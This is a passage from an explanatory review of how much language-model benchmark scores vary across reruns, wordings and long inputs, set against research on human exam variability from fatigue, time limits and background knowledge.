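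*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results vary under identical conditions. The researchers ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies 30 times each on six tasks, including science problems, computer code and sonnets. The strategies, all tested on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, ranged from a direct answer to programs that call the model repeatedly and search through its partial solutions.

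A single run can mislead even when the difference between two systems is real. On questions that require facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini outscored Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so someone who ran each model once would fail to see o4-mini ahead about one time in eight.

For some of the strategies, the researchers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.35 and then to zero. Scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more, so random draws can't explain all of the variation.

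The experiment didn't identify the other causes. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest batching, other differences in the provider's infrastructure, and the routing of tokens to different parts of a model, but tested none of these. They also point out that a strategy may itself include random choices, so its results could vary even if the model always gave the same output. The temperature result is therefore weaker evidence about a model that simply answers an exam question.

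They also tried clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers, which raised the average score but left the spread unchanged. More reasoning effort made three newer models use more tokens, but did not reliably raise their scores or make them more consistent. This result is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' figures, in which the spread grew every time the prompt asked for more elaborate reasoning.

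In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the search strategies normally use the model's own judgement to decide which partial solutions to pursue. When the researchers replaced this judgement with one that was always correct, the results improved and varied less. This suggests that unreliable checks on intermediate steps cause some of the variation, at least in programs that depend on them.

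### How much of the variance comes from reruns

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided up the variance of all their scores. They removed the differences between tasks, systems and items, including the tendency of particular systems to do well on particular items. They then looked for a *repeat effect*, a difference between one run and another. It accounted for 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. The unexplained remainder was 26.7% and 24.8%, respectively.

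A repeat effect is a single number for a whole run, so a small one doesn't mean that the answers stay the same from run to run. Suppose a model gets item 7 right and item 8 wrong in one run, and does the reverse in the next. Two answers have changed, but the total score is the same, so the repeat effect is zero and the changes end up in the unexplained remainder.

For the model with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, all the variance comes from random differences between runs. But on a 60-item test, the repeat effect would account for only about one sixtieth of this variance, or 1.7%, and the rest would look unexplained.

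The tasks in ReasonBENCH have between 50 and 109 items. If answers to different items were independent, the repeat effect for the models would be about 0.3% of the total variance by chance. The reported 0.6% is higher, so some runs may have been slightly better than others across items, but most of the noise must have affected items separately.

Most of the unexplained quarter is therefore very probably item-level noise, because once an analysis has removed a model's average on each item, only differences between runs on the same item remain. Adding the repeat effect and a further 0.8% associated with the number of tokens used brings run-to-run variability to about 28% of the variance in the comparison of models. This is an inference from how the analysis works, since Potatmitis and colleagues left measuring variation within items to future work.

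Wang's result seems different because the study measured the gap between two models' scores on the same items. In that gap, the noise from reruns usually exceeds the noise from the choice of items. An item that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out. For example, if a model with success rates of 1, 0.5 and 0 on three items is compared with an identical copy, the expected gap is zero whichever items are chosen. Their scores can still differ, because each has an even chance of getting the middle item right.

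On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from reruns. The ratio was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on repairing real software. Both sets of findings can be true because items differ greatly in difficulty, and the same ones are mostly difficult for similar models.

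### Which items change from run to run

The average amount of noise doesn't show how it is spread over items. The models in ReasonBENCH scored about 50% on average, so the total variance was about 0.25, and noise made up 28% of that, or 0.07. Within-item variance would average about 0.07 if every item had a success rate of either 92% or 8%. It would also average 0.07 if a model had a 50% chance of success on 28% of the items and, on each of the others, was either always right or always wrong.

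Thirty runs would easily distinguish these cases. In the first, very few items would be answered correctly every time, because an item with a 92% success rate has only an 8% chance of coming out right 30 times in a row. In the second, about 72% of the items would never change.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt with no failures in a few runs may still fail sometimes. For example, an item that a model answers correctly 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being answered correctly in all of five runs. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

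Recent evidence on easy questions fits the pattern in which most answers are stable and a minority are not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The highest scorer was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

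Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Under the stricter score, a model has to succeed across both the repeated runs and the variants, so the score covers more than asking the same question again and again, which is how Rojas describes the exam. The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore mixes run-to-run variability with the effect of changing the question.

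The strict score must cover more than four attempts per family. A model that is right 96% of the time fails on 4% of its attempts. If the score covered only four attempts per family, those failures could affect at most 16% of the families, and the score couldn't fall below 84%, but one of the five models scored 80.5%.

If a model must answer each of a family's four questions correctly four times, it needs 16 correct answers per family. With an independent 97% chance on every attempt, it would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The five models did much better than that, so their failures must cluster in a minority of families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which also suggests clustering.

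The five models also got every family right at least once, so they probably did not lack the ability altogether, although a model could still fail one variant in a family every time.

The exam probably overstates how often models miss easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. An ordinary set of easy questions would include many that no model ever misses.

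Inconsistency is also common in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that every model tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. Over 24 months of development, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

### What averaging and voting can remove

Averaging over several runs reduces the random part of a score without changing what the score measures. With k independent runs, the variance from reruns falls to 1/k of its original size. On the 60-item test, the model that always answered 20 items correctly, always missed 20 and guessed on 20 had scores with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. The average of 25 runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but the model would still get half the answers right in a typical run.

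Averaging over reruns doesn't remove the variation that comes from which items happen to be on the test. Comparing two models on the same items removes much of it, as Wang shows for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model is run once and their scores are analyzed separately, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them item by item and averaging over reruns reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

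Majority voting is different because it produces a new answer, the one the model gives most often over several attempts at an item. If the correct answer has a 60% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 40%, a vote is right 68% of the time over five runs and 85% over 25. If the chances are reversed, a vote over 25 runs is right only 15% of the time. Voting makes the final answer more consistent in both cases, but it improves accuracy only in the first.

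Voting works better when the wrong answers are spread over several options. Suppose we take a vote across runs of the 60-item model on the 20 items it gets right half the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three distractors, the correct answer will nearly always win, and the model's overall score will rise from 50% to almost 67%. If its wrong answers all fall on the same distractor, each vote will be right only half the time. The overall score will still average 50% and vary as much as before, however many runs are included.

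Wang notes that voting usually leaves some noise, and that fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) works only while the model stays exactly the same.

In ReasonBENCH, a single reasoning chain scored 0.28 on average, while a vote over several chains scored 0.23 and varied the most from run to run of all ten strategies. The tasks may partly explain this. Two runs rarely write the same sonnet or piece of code, so there may be no most common answer to choose. Voting is much better suited to multiple-choice exams, because every run has to pick from the same few options.

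### A person learns and a model restarts

The improvement in the syllogism experiment shows why retest variability always combines chance with some real change in the person. Even with new questions, people would have been more familiar with the format on their second attempt.

A model can start the test afresh, provided nobody has changed the system since the last run. The provider of a commercial service may update its infrastructure, so a rerun a month later may not take place under the same conditions.

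A rerun would be more like a human retest if the model could see its earlier attempt. Reflexion, one of the strategies in ReasonBENCH, has the model criticise its previous attempts and try again. It scored 0.31, compared with 0.30 for a similar strategy without this step, and their confidence intervals overlap. On these tasks, at least, a small model gained little from seeing its earlier attempts.

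Another way to compare people and models is to give both the same questions twice and count how often each repeats an answer. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) does this with survey questions, where a score of +0.22 means that a model repeats its answers 22 percentage points more often than people do. But repeating an opinion on a survey is different from reaching the same solution to a reasoning problem twice.

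Reliability, the correlation between first and second scores, allows a rough comparison of people and models on reasoning tests. The scores of the 12 models in ReasonBENCH have a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, and the confidence intervals imply that one model's score varies by about 2.8 points from run to run. Running all 12 models twice would therefore give two sets of scores with a correlation of about 0.96. When people retake the GRE, the correlation is 0.82 for the verbal section and 0.91 for the quantitative section.

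By this measure, models are at least as consistent as people, but the comparison favors them. They answered the same 509 items each time, far more than a GRE section contains. Their abilities also ranged very widely, which raises the correlation. With a short test, new questions and 12 models of similar ability, the correlation would be lower and could easily drop below that for people.

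## Human exam records: the effects of knowledge, fatigue and time

Retests show how much a person's score changes between sittings, but not why. To find out, researchers need situations in which one suspected cause varies while everything else stays the same. Large exams sometimes create these by accident. For example, Brazil's exam authority shuffles its questions to make cheating harder, and Danish schools schedule tests for whenever a computer room is free.

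SAT records give an upper bound on how much some of these causes can matter. The College Board, which owns the SAT, has the scores of nearly 100,000 students who took the paper test in the fall of 2022 and again the following spring. *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between their two reading and writing scores. Lasting differences between students therefore account for about 89% of the variance. The other 11% comes from everything that changed between the two sittings, including tiredness, luck with the questions and differences in how much students improved over the winter. Together, these changes have a standard deviation about a third as large as that of the students' scores (√0.11 = 0.33).

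This limit applies only to fatigue that varies from one exam to the next. A student who tires in the third hour of every long exam loses points every time, and those losses are indistinguishable from lower ability in a retest.

### Falling accuracy over a long exam

The ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, lasts ten hours over two days, with no scheduled breaks. Students answer 90 multiple-choice questions each day and write an essay on the second day. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2023) used the exam records of 15 million high-school students to measure how accuracy changes as the day goes on.

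Average accuracy starts at about 45% and ends at about 24%. A straight line fitted to accuracy across all the questions falls by 21.4 percentage points a day. But the questions near the end might be harder, which would lower accuracy even if nobody got tired.

Random question order solves this problem. Each student gets one of four booklets at random, all with the same questions but in a different order within each subject. One science question was number 46 in the gray booklet, where 40.8% of students got it right, and number 87 in the blue booklet, where 29.9% did. The two groups of students were equally able on average, so the later position must account for the 10.9-point difference.

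That question is an extreme case. When Reyes compared every question with itself across the booklets, moving a question one place later lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, or 7.2 points over a whole day. The observed fall therefore splits into two parts:

observed fall (21.4) = effect of position (7.2) + differences between questions (14.2)

About two-thirds of the apparent fatigue was really a difference in the questions.

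Running out of time could also produce a position effect. Reyes gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. Very few students left questions blank, and accuracy was already falling in the first half of each day, when nobody was short of time. The small number of blanks is weak evidence, though, because a student in a hurry can guess.

If everyone's accuracy fell by the same amount, fatigue would lower the average score without adding to the differences between students. Reyes therefore fitted a separate line for each student, predicting accuracy from a question's position and difficulty. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.8 points a day, and the standard deviation of this fall between students was 8.8 points after removing estimation error. If these changes follow a normal curve, about a quarter of students didn't decline.

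Reyes calls a student's rate of decline *cognitive endurance*, and treats accuracy at the start of the day as ability. The standard deviation of ability is 13.2 points. Differences in endurance have no effect on the first question and grow to a standard deviation of 8.8 points by the last, so they average about 4.4 points over the exam. The variance from ability is therefore about nine times the variance from endurance (13.2² against 4.4²). This comparison is rough because the two estimates are negatively correlated, as students who start near the level of guessing have little room to get worse.

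Endurance seems to be a fairly stable trait, so some of what people call fatigue is a lasting difference between students rather than the effect of a bad day. Among students who took the ENEM in two years, the correlation between their two endurance estimates was only 0.30, compared with 0.77 for ability. But an endurance estimate from one exam is noisy. The estimates have a standard deviation of 14.4 points, while the real differences between students have a standard deviation of 8.8, so even a perfectly stable trait would give a correlation of only about 0.37 (8.8² / 14.4²), not far above the observed 0.30.

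Endurance also varies with background. Reyes calculates that halving the length of the ENEM would narrow the score gaps between richer and poorer students by 26% to 29%, because poorer students' accuracy falls faster during the exam than that of richer students with the same ability.

Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, found a similar pattern in two international school tests, TIMSS for fourth-graders and PISA for 15-year-olds. On TIMSS, accuracy fell about three times as fast in poor countries as in rich ones. Within the United States, it fell 72% faster among Black and Hispanic students than among White students. These groups started at very different levels of accuracy, so their rates of decline are hard to compare.

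Shuffling the questions can itself affect performance, since a student who meets several hard questions early may lose heart. Anaya, Iriberri and colleagues, in *Understanding Performance in Test Taking*, found that the order of easy and hard questions matters, including on PISA. Galkiewicz, Marcus and Siedler looked at more than 8,000 online tests at two German universities and found no sign that a harder opening question changed the overall result. Both findings could be right, because one hard opening question is a much smaller change than ordering a whole test from hard to easy.

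### Time of day and breaks

The ENEM studies measure fatigue that builds up during a test, but people can also arrive tired. In *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016) examined this using two million tests taken by 570,376 Danish schoolchildren aged 8 to 15. Teachers had to book a computer room, so the hour of the test depended on the timetable rather than on the child.

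Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day that a test was taken. A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each child's scores only with that child's scores in other years, so schools giving weaker classes the late slots can't explain it.

These effects are tiny. The GRE figures from ETS imply a standard deviation of about 9 points in verbal reasoning. If GRE candidates responded as Danish children did, starting an hour later would lower their scores by less than a tenth of a point, far below the test's standard error of 3.17.

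Time and breaks affected weaker students more. At the 10th percentile of scores, each hour lowered scores by 1.3% of a standard deviation and a break raised them by 2.7%. Near the top, each hour lowered scores by 0.4% and a break made no difference. So fatigue widens the gap between weak and strong students a little, but even for weak students, five hours without a break would lower scores by only about 6.5% of a standard deviation.

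Gino later faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators explain who handled the data for their joint papers, Sievertsen alone had access to the Danish records and Gino took no part in the analysis. Any researcher with access to Statistics Denmark's data can check the result.

The study can't distinguish tiredness from other effects of the time of day. A child tested at one o'clock has sat through more lessons than one tested at nine, but may also be hungrier or may be a morning person. The improvement after breaks makes mental fatigue a reasonable explanation, although food and fresh air could also contribute to it.

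### Feeling tired without doing worse

People who sit a long exam nearly always say that it tired them, but several experiments suggest that their answers don't always get worse.

Ackerman and Kanfer (2009), in *Test Length and Cognitive Fatigue*, had 239 first-year university students each take three SAT-type sessions lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. The researchers balanced the order of the sessions so that practice wouldn't favor any one length. The students felt more tired in the longer sessions but scored higher on average.

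This is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment compared each student's own scores across sessions, so lasting differences between students cancel out. If scores in two sessions correlate at about 0.88, as GRE verbal scores do in ETS's figures, the standard error of the average difference is only about 0.03 standard deviations. At the ENEM's rate of decline, scores would have been about 0.12 standard deviations lower in the longest session than in the shortest, and an experiment of this size should have detected that.

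The sessions were about as long as a day of the ENEM, so length doesn't explain the disagreement, but differences between the participants might. Ackerman and Kanfer tested university students, most of whom had presumably done well on such tests before, and the Danish data suggest that strong students lose very little. ENEM takers include millions of weaker students, who average 34% on a very hard exam.

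Test-takers may also feel tired without becoming less accurate. Tiredness may reflect how unpleasant it is to keep going rather than how much capacity is left. A runner with aching legs can often hold the same pace by trying harder, and a tired student can often stay accurate in the same way when the score matters. Practice can also offset or outweigh fatigue, because someone who has just answered 20 data sufficiency questions understands the format better than at the start.

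Smaller studies are less informative. In *A Study of Fatigue Effects from the New SAT* (2004), Liu, Allspach and colleagues randomly assigned 97 people to an SAT with no essay, an essay at the start or an essay at the end. The longer tests may have made people feel tired, but the researchers found no effect on performance. But with about 32 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers could easily have missed a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, which would matter seriously to an applicant.

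In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, biology students took 100-question exams that lasted about two hours on average. They did equally well in both halves of two exams, and on the third their accuracy rose from 74% in the first half to 79% in the second. This comparison has the same flaw as the raw ENEM figures unless the halves were equally difficult, but here easier late questions could have offset the effect of fatigue.

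Another possible reason that tired people do worse is that they stop caring, even though they could keep up their accuracy. Brown and colleagues tested this in six primary schools in India by offering some of the children toys for good scores. The toys sharply improved accuracy at the beginning of the tests, but accuracy then fell just as steeply as it did without them. Wanting to do well evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline, at least for young children.

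Practice did help in the same experiment. Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 1,636 children to three groups. During some of their study periods, one group worked on mathematics problems, one worked on puzzles such as mazes, and one had an ordinary study hall with little concentrated work. The first two groups got 10 to 20 extra hours of practice over several months. The children then took tests of listening, mathematics and abstract reasoning, with the questions in random order and plenty of time.

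In the study-hall group, the chance of getting a given question right fell by 12% from the beginning to the end of a test. Practice reduced the decline in the second half by about 22%, and practising with puzzles worked as well as practising with mathematics. Practice made little difference to the first questions, especially in the listening and reasoning tests. If the children had simply become more confident or learned relevant facts, they should have done better from the start. This is good evidence that people can train endurance, and that children differ in it partly because of their schooling.

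In 2024 the College Board replaced the three-hour paper SAT in the United States with a digital one of just over two hours. Patterson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the paper and digital reading scores of about 90,000 students who took both, compared with 0.89 for those who took the paper test twice. If differences in stamina during the third hour had greatly affected how students ranked, removing that hour should have lowered the correlation more. The digital exam also has shorter passages and adjusts its difficulty to the student, so even this small drop may have nothing to do with fatigue.

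### How much a time limit matters

Time pressure is easier to study than fatigue because researchers can give some people more time. For *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (2003), Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline had 15,948 GRE candidates take an additional verbal or quantitative test under either the normal time limit or one 50% longer. The extra time raised scores by about 7 points in each subject, on the 200-to-800 scale that the GRE then used. The standard deviation of scores was at least 100 points, so the gain was at most 0.07 standard deviations.

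In *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003) removed questions without changing the time limit. Students had 30 minutes for a verbal section with 35, 27 or 23 questions, and they compared results on the 23 questions that all three versions shared. Cutting the section from 35 questions to 23 raised the average time available per question from 51 seconds to 78. Students gained less than 10 points on the verbal test and less than 30 on a similar mathematics test.

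Students with SAT scores of 400 or below gained nothing from extra time. A student who has never learned to factor a quadratic will still be stuck after another 27 seconds, because extra time helps only those who know roughly how to use it. This result is some of the clearest evidence in the exam records that weak scores come mainly from missing knowledge or skill rather than from too little time.

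The GRE study is slight evidence for the opposite, since lower-ability candidates gained a little more from extra time on the quantitative test. But most GRE candidates have been to college, so even the weakest may know enough mathematics to use the extra time.

In *Extra time in assessments*, Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Most studies found some benefit from extra time, often a larger one for disabled students. The size of the benefit varied so much that the reviewers' only general conclusion was that the effect depends on the test and the group of students. They also note that extra time can make up for slow work but not for a lack of knowledge.

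An average gain doesn't show how widely people's gains vary. If extra time raises the average score by 7 points, everyone might gain 7, or one person in ten might gain 70 and the rest nothing. In the second case, the time limit would make no difference to most people's scores, but a few people's scores would greatly understate their ability. This is why exam boards give extra time to candidates with a reading disability even when it barely changes everyone else's average score.

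### Background knowledge

Background knowledge is probably a much larger source of variation than fatigue or time, but it is also harder to isolate. Exams are supposed to measure some of this knowledge, such as the rules of algebra, but other knowledge helps by accident. For example, a student who has read three books about volcanoes will find a passage on magma easier, even though the reading test isn't meant to measure knowledge of volcanoes.

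The best-known demonstration is a small experiment by Recht and Leslie (1988), *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*. Sixty-four junior-high students read a description of half an inning of baseball, then acted it out with figures on a model field and retold it. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did much better than good readers who knew little.

A real exam dilutes this effect by covering many topics. Suppose knowing the topic of a passage raises a student's accuracy on its questions by 10 points, and each student happens to know one topic in four. On a test with nine passages of equal weight, the number in the old paper SAT, luck with the topics would give scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 54 passages, the number in the new digital SAT, it would be about 0.6 points. The change to short passages therefore probably made topic luck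 less important.

Field of study seems to have a similarly modest effect. *The Interaction of Student Major-Field Group and Text Content in TOEFL Reading Comprehension* (Hale, 1988) compared science students with humanities and social science students on a test of English as a foreign language. Each group did relatively better on passages close to its own field, but the differences were small.

The calculation about topic luck assumes that knowing one topic is independent of knowing another. This is false, because someone who reads widely will recognise more of the topics than someone who reads little. Their advantage doesn't average out over passages or retests. It becomes part of the lasting difference between students, where it is very hard to tell apart from reasoning ability.

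Test makers can look for individual questions that favor people with knowledge the test isn't meant to measure. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability but different backgrounds have unequal chances of getting it right. Two groups' overall success rates can differ without it. Suppose strong students get a question right 80% of the time and weak students 50%, whichever group they belong to. If three-quarters of group A are strong but only a quarter of group B, then 72.5% of group A and 57.5% of group B will answer correctly. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability between the groups.

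For an example in which it doesn't, consider a mathematics problem about how many balls a cricket team faces in 20 overs. The arithmetic is trivial, but a student needs to know that an over has six balls. To check the question, the test maker sorts students by their scores on the rest of the test and compares cricket fans with everyone else at each level. These are invented results:

| Score on the rest of the test | Cricket fans correct | Others correct | Fans' odds ÷ others' odds |
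|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 33% | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| Middle | 67% | 50% | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| High | 80% | 67% | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At every level, the fans' odds are twice as high. In an item response model, this amounts to an extra term for the group:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + 0.69 for cricket fans

0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. ETS multiplies this logarithm by 2.35 to express the gap on its difficulty scale, which gives 1.63. A gap of 1.5 or more puts a question in ETS's most serious category if the data also show clearly that the true gap is above 1. Reviewers would then probably remove the question or rewrite it, for example by saying how many balls are in an over.

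One such question has little effect on a total score. On a 50-question test, an advantage of 17 points on one question raises the fans' average by about a third of a percentage point. The effect is larger when many questions favor the same group, but that is also when the method works worst, because it matches people of equal ability using their scores on the rest of the test. If every question were about cricket, the fans would score higher throughout, their higher scores would count as greater ability, and no single question would stand out.

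### How the effects compare

The table below gives the main results in standard deviations of students' scores on each exam. For the ENEM, one standard deviation is 11.6 percentage points. The position effect is 3.6 points, half of 7.2, because it builds up gradually over the day.

| Source | Size in standard deviations | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between students, SAT reading and writing | 0.94 | separates students |
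| Everything that changes between two sittings, SAT reading and writing | 0.33 | separates sittings |
| Endurance, ENEM (a student one standard deviation above average) | 0.38 | separates students |
| Position of the questions, ENEM | 0.31 | lowers the average |
| About 50% more time per question, SAT mathematics | under 0.3 | raises the average |
| About 50% more time per question, SAT verbal | under 0.1 | raises the average |
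| 50% more time, GRE | up to 0.07 | raises the average |
| A break before the test, Danish schools | 0.017 | raises the average |
| A test one hour later, Danish schools | 0.009 | lowers the average |

The figures come from different exams and shouldn't be added up. The lasting differences of 0.94 also include any stable differences in endurance and speed. Even so, they are clearly the largest factor. Momentary fatigue is a small one and matters much less than what the test-taker could do a month earlier.

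This supports only part of Tang and colleagues' explanation of human variation. Knowledge and fatigue both matter, as they say, but their effects differ greatly in size. Exam records also can't show how much of the lasting differences between students comes from knowledge, reasoning skill or strategy, since a student brings all three to every sitting.

### Long inputs instead of long days

A language model that answers each question in a separate run can't get tired. But if an examiner puts the whole test into one conversation, the model processes all the earlier questions and answers again each time it writes a new answer. This longer input can lower its accuracy.

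One possible reason is that the model fails to find the relevant sentence among thousands of others. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was the whole explanation by lengthening mathematics, coding and factual questions with irrelevant material and checking whether models could still retrieve the necessary text. Even when retrieval was perfect, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, depending on the model and task. It also fell when the added material was blank space, so distraction can't fully explain the loss.

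This resembles the decline people show over a long exam, but a person recovers after a night's sleep, while a model recovers as soon as someone deletes the extra text. If the same long input precedes question 80 in every run, the model has the same lower chance of answering it correctly each time. The effect would therefore appear as a difference between questions, and an examiner could separate it from difficulty by randomizing the question order, as in Brazil.

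Conversations can also make a model less consistent. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave 15 models instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics problems, either all at once or one piece per message. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces.

The researchers repeated the conversations and compared the best and worst results for each task. Performance in the best runs fell by only about 15%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but less reliably. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance stayed close to its original level, so splitting up the wording wasn't the main problem. Models tended to guess missing details early and then stick with their guesses.

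These effects are larger than any in the human fatigue studies, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected. The second problem doesn't arise in an ordinary multiple-choice exam, because each question gives all its information at once.

### Familiar content in logical reasoning

A model's knowledge doesn't change from run to run, but it can still make performance differ between models and between items, as it does with people. This is easiest to see in logic problems, where knowledge of the world is supposed to be irrelevant.

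The argument "All fish can swim. Salmon can swim. Therefore, salmon are fish" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because ducks can swim too and they aren't fish. The argument "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly" has a false conclusion that does follow from its premises. A person who judges whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is true will get both wrong.

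In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard measured how much the believability of a conclusion affects whether people accept an argument. Their participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference of 33 points. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%, a difference of 61 points. The syllogisms about architects and bakers in the retest experiment largely avoid this problem because few people have firm beliefs about how these groups overlap.

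*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that several models, now old, also reasoned more accurately on similar problems when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge. The effect appeared in simple inferences, in syllogisms and in a puzzle where the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule.

Later work suggests that the bias can be traced to activity inside the models. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues altered this activity while the models judged arguments, and could make them rely more or less on whether a conclusion was believable. An adaptive version of the method raised some models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

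For both people and models, familiar content produces errors that depend on the item. If a model accepts the salmon argument in 90% of its runs, random decoding explains why the other 10% differ, but not why the model usually gets the answer wrong. A researcher could test for the effect of familiar content by replacing the salmon with an invented animal. A respondent who was relying on the truth of the conclusion should then be less likely to accept the argument, even though its logical form is the same.

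## Experiments that change the wording or order of a question

Replacing the salmon with an invented animal is one example of a general method. A researcher takes a question with a known answer, changes its form in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and counts how many responses change. For example, "A train covers 120 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" could become "What is the average speed of a train that takes two hours to travel 120 km?" Anyone who can solve one version should be able to solve the other.

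As with reruns, accuracy can stay the same while results on individual questions change, so a study that reports only the change in accuracy can miss this variability. A study that counts changed results also needs to compare that count with the number that change when the model gets the original wording twice.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and gave them to eight models. One of the tests, LogiQA, resembles the LSAT, since it combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning. The alterations fall into four groups:

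- noise in the text, such as typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end
- added text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases, which the model GPT-4o wrote

The table shows the average accuracy of four of the models over the six tests, in percent.

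| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Rewording the questions lowered most models' scores only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points on the three kinds of paraphrase, and Qwen3-32B at most 0.5. Typos lowered scores more, but the setting was harsh, with a 50% chance of a typo in every word. The train question might have become "A trian covres 120 km in 2 huors. What is its aevrage speed?" An automated check of 2,400 noisy questions found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. But a question can keep all its information and still become harder for both people and models to read.

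GPT-5 is an exception. Its score fell about 5 points with paraphrases, but also nearly 4 with extra spaces around punctuation and 4 with a persona. Such similar drops are odd for such different changes. A lucky run on the original wording can't explain them, because padding barely lowered the score. Some other condition may have differed between the runs.

Romanou and colleagues also split each model's variance into parts between and within items, as in the earlier analysis of reruns, but they compared versions of a question instead of repeated runs. The variance within items was about half of the total in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For a model that averages 75%, the total variance is 0.19. A quarter of that would be within items if the model's result never changed across versions for 81% of the items and it got half the versions right for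 each of the other 19%.

This share depends on the test. It was more than half on MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On LogiQA and MathQA, the two tests most like the reasoning exams, most of the variance lay between items. The share also depends on which alterations the researchers include, and would probably be lower without the heavy typos.

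Asking for a reasoning chain reduced the drop in accuracy only slightly. When questions had typos, missing small words or extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 2.79 points without a chain and by 2.38 points with one. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout, so its results probably understate what it can do at its normal setting.

### Separating wording from chance

A more serious limitation is that each model answered each version only once. If a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right however it is worded, it will get about half the versions right. The calculation then attributes all this variation to wording, although wording had no effect.

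Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their share an upper bound. They also give the formula that a study with repeated runs could use:

total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between runs of one wording

Suppose a model gets an item right 80% of the time in half of its wordings and 40% of the time in the other half. Its average is 60%, so the variance within the item is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each success rate is 0.2 from the average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The remaining 0.20 comes from chance, and is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6. With one run per wording, a researcher would attribute the whole 0.24 to wording, which is six times its actual contribution.

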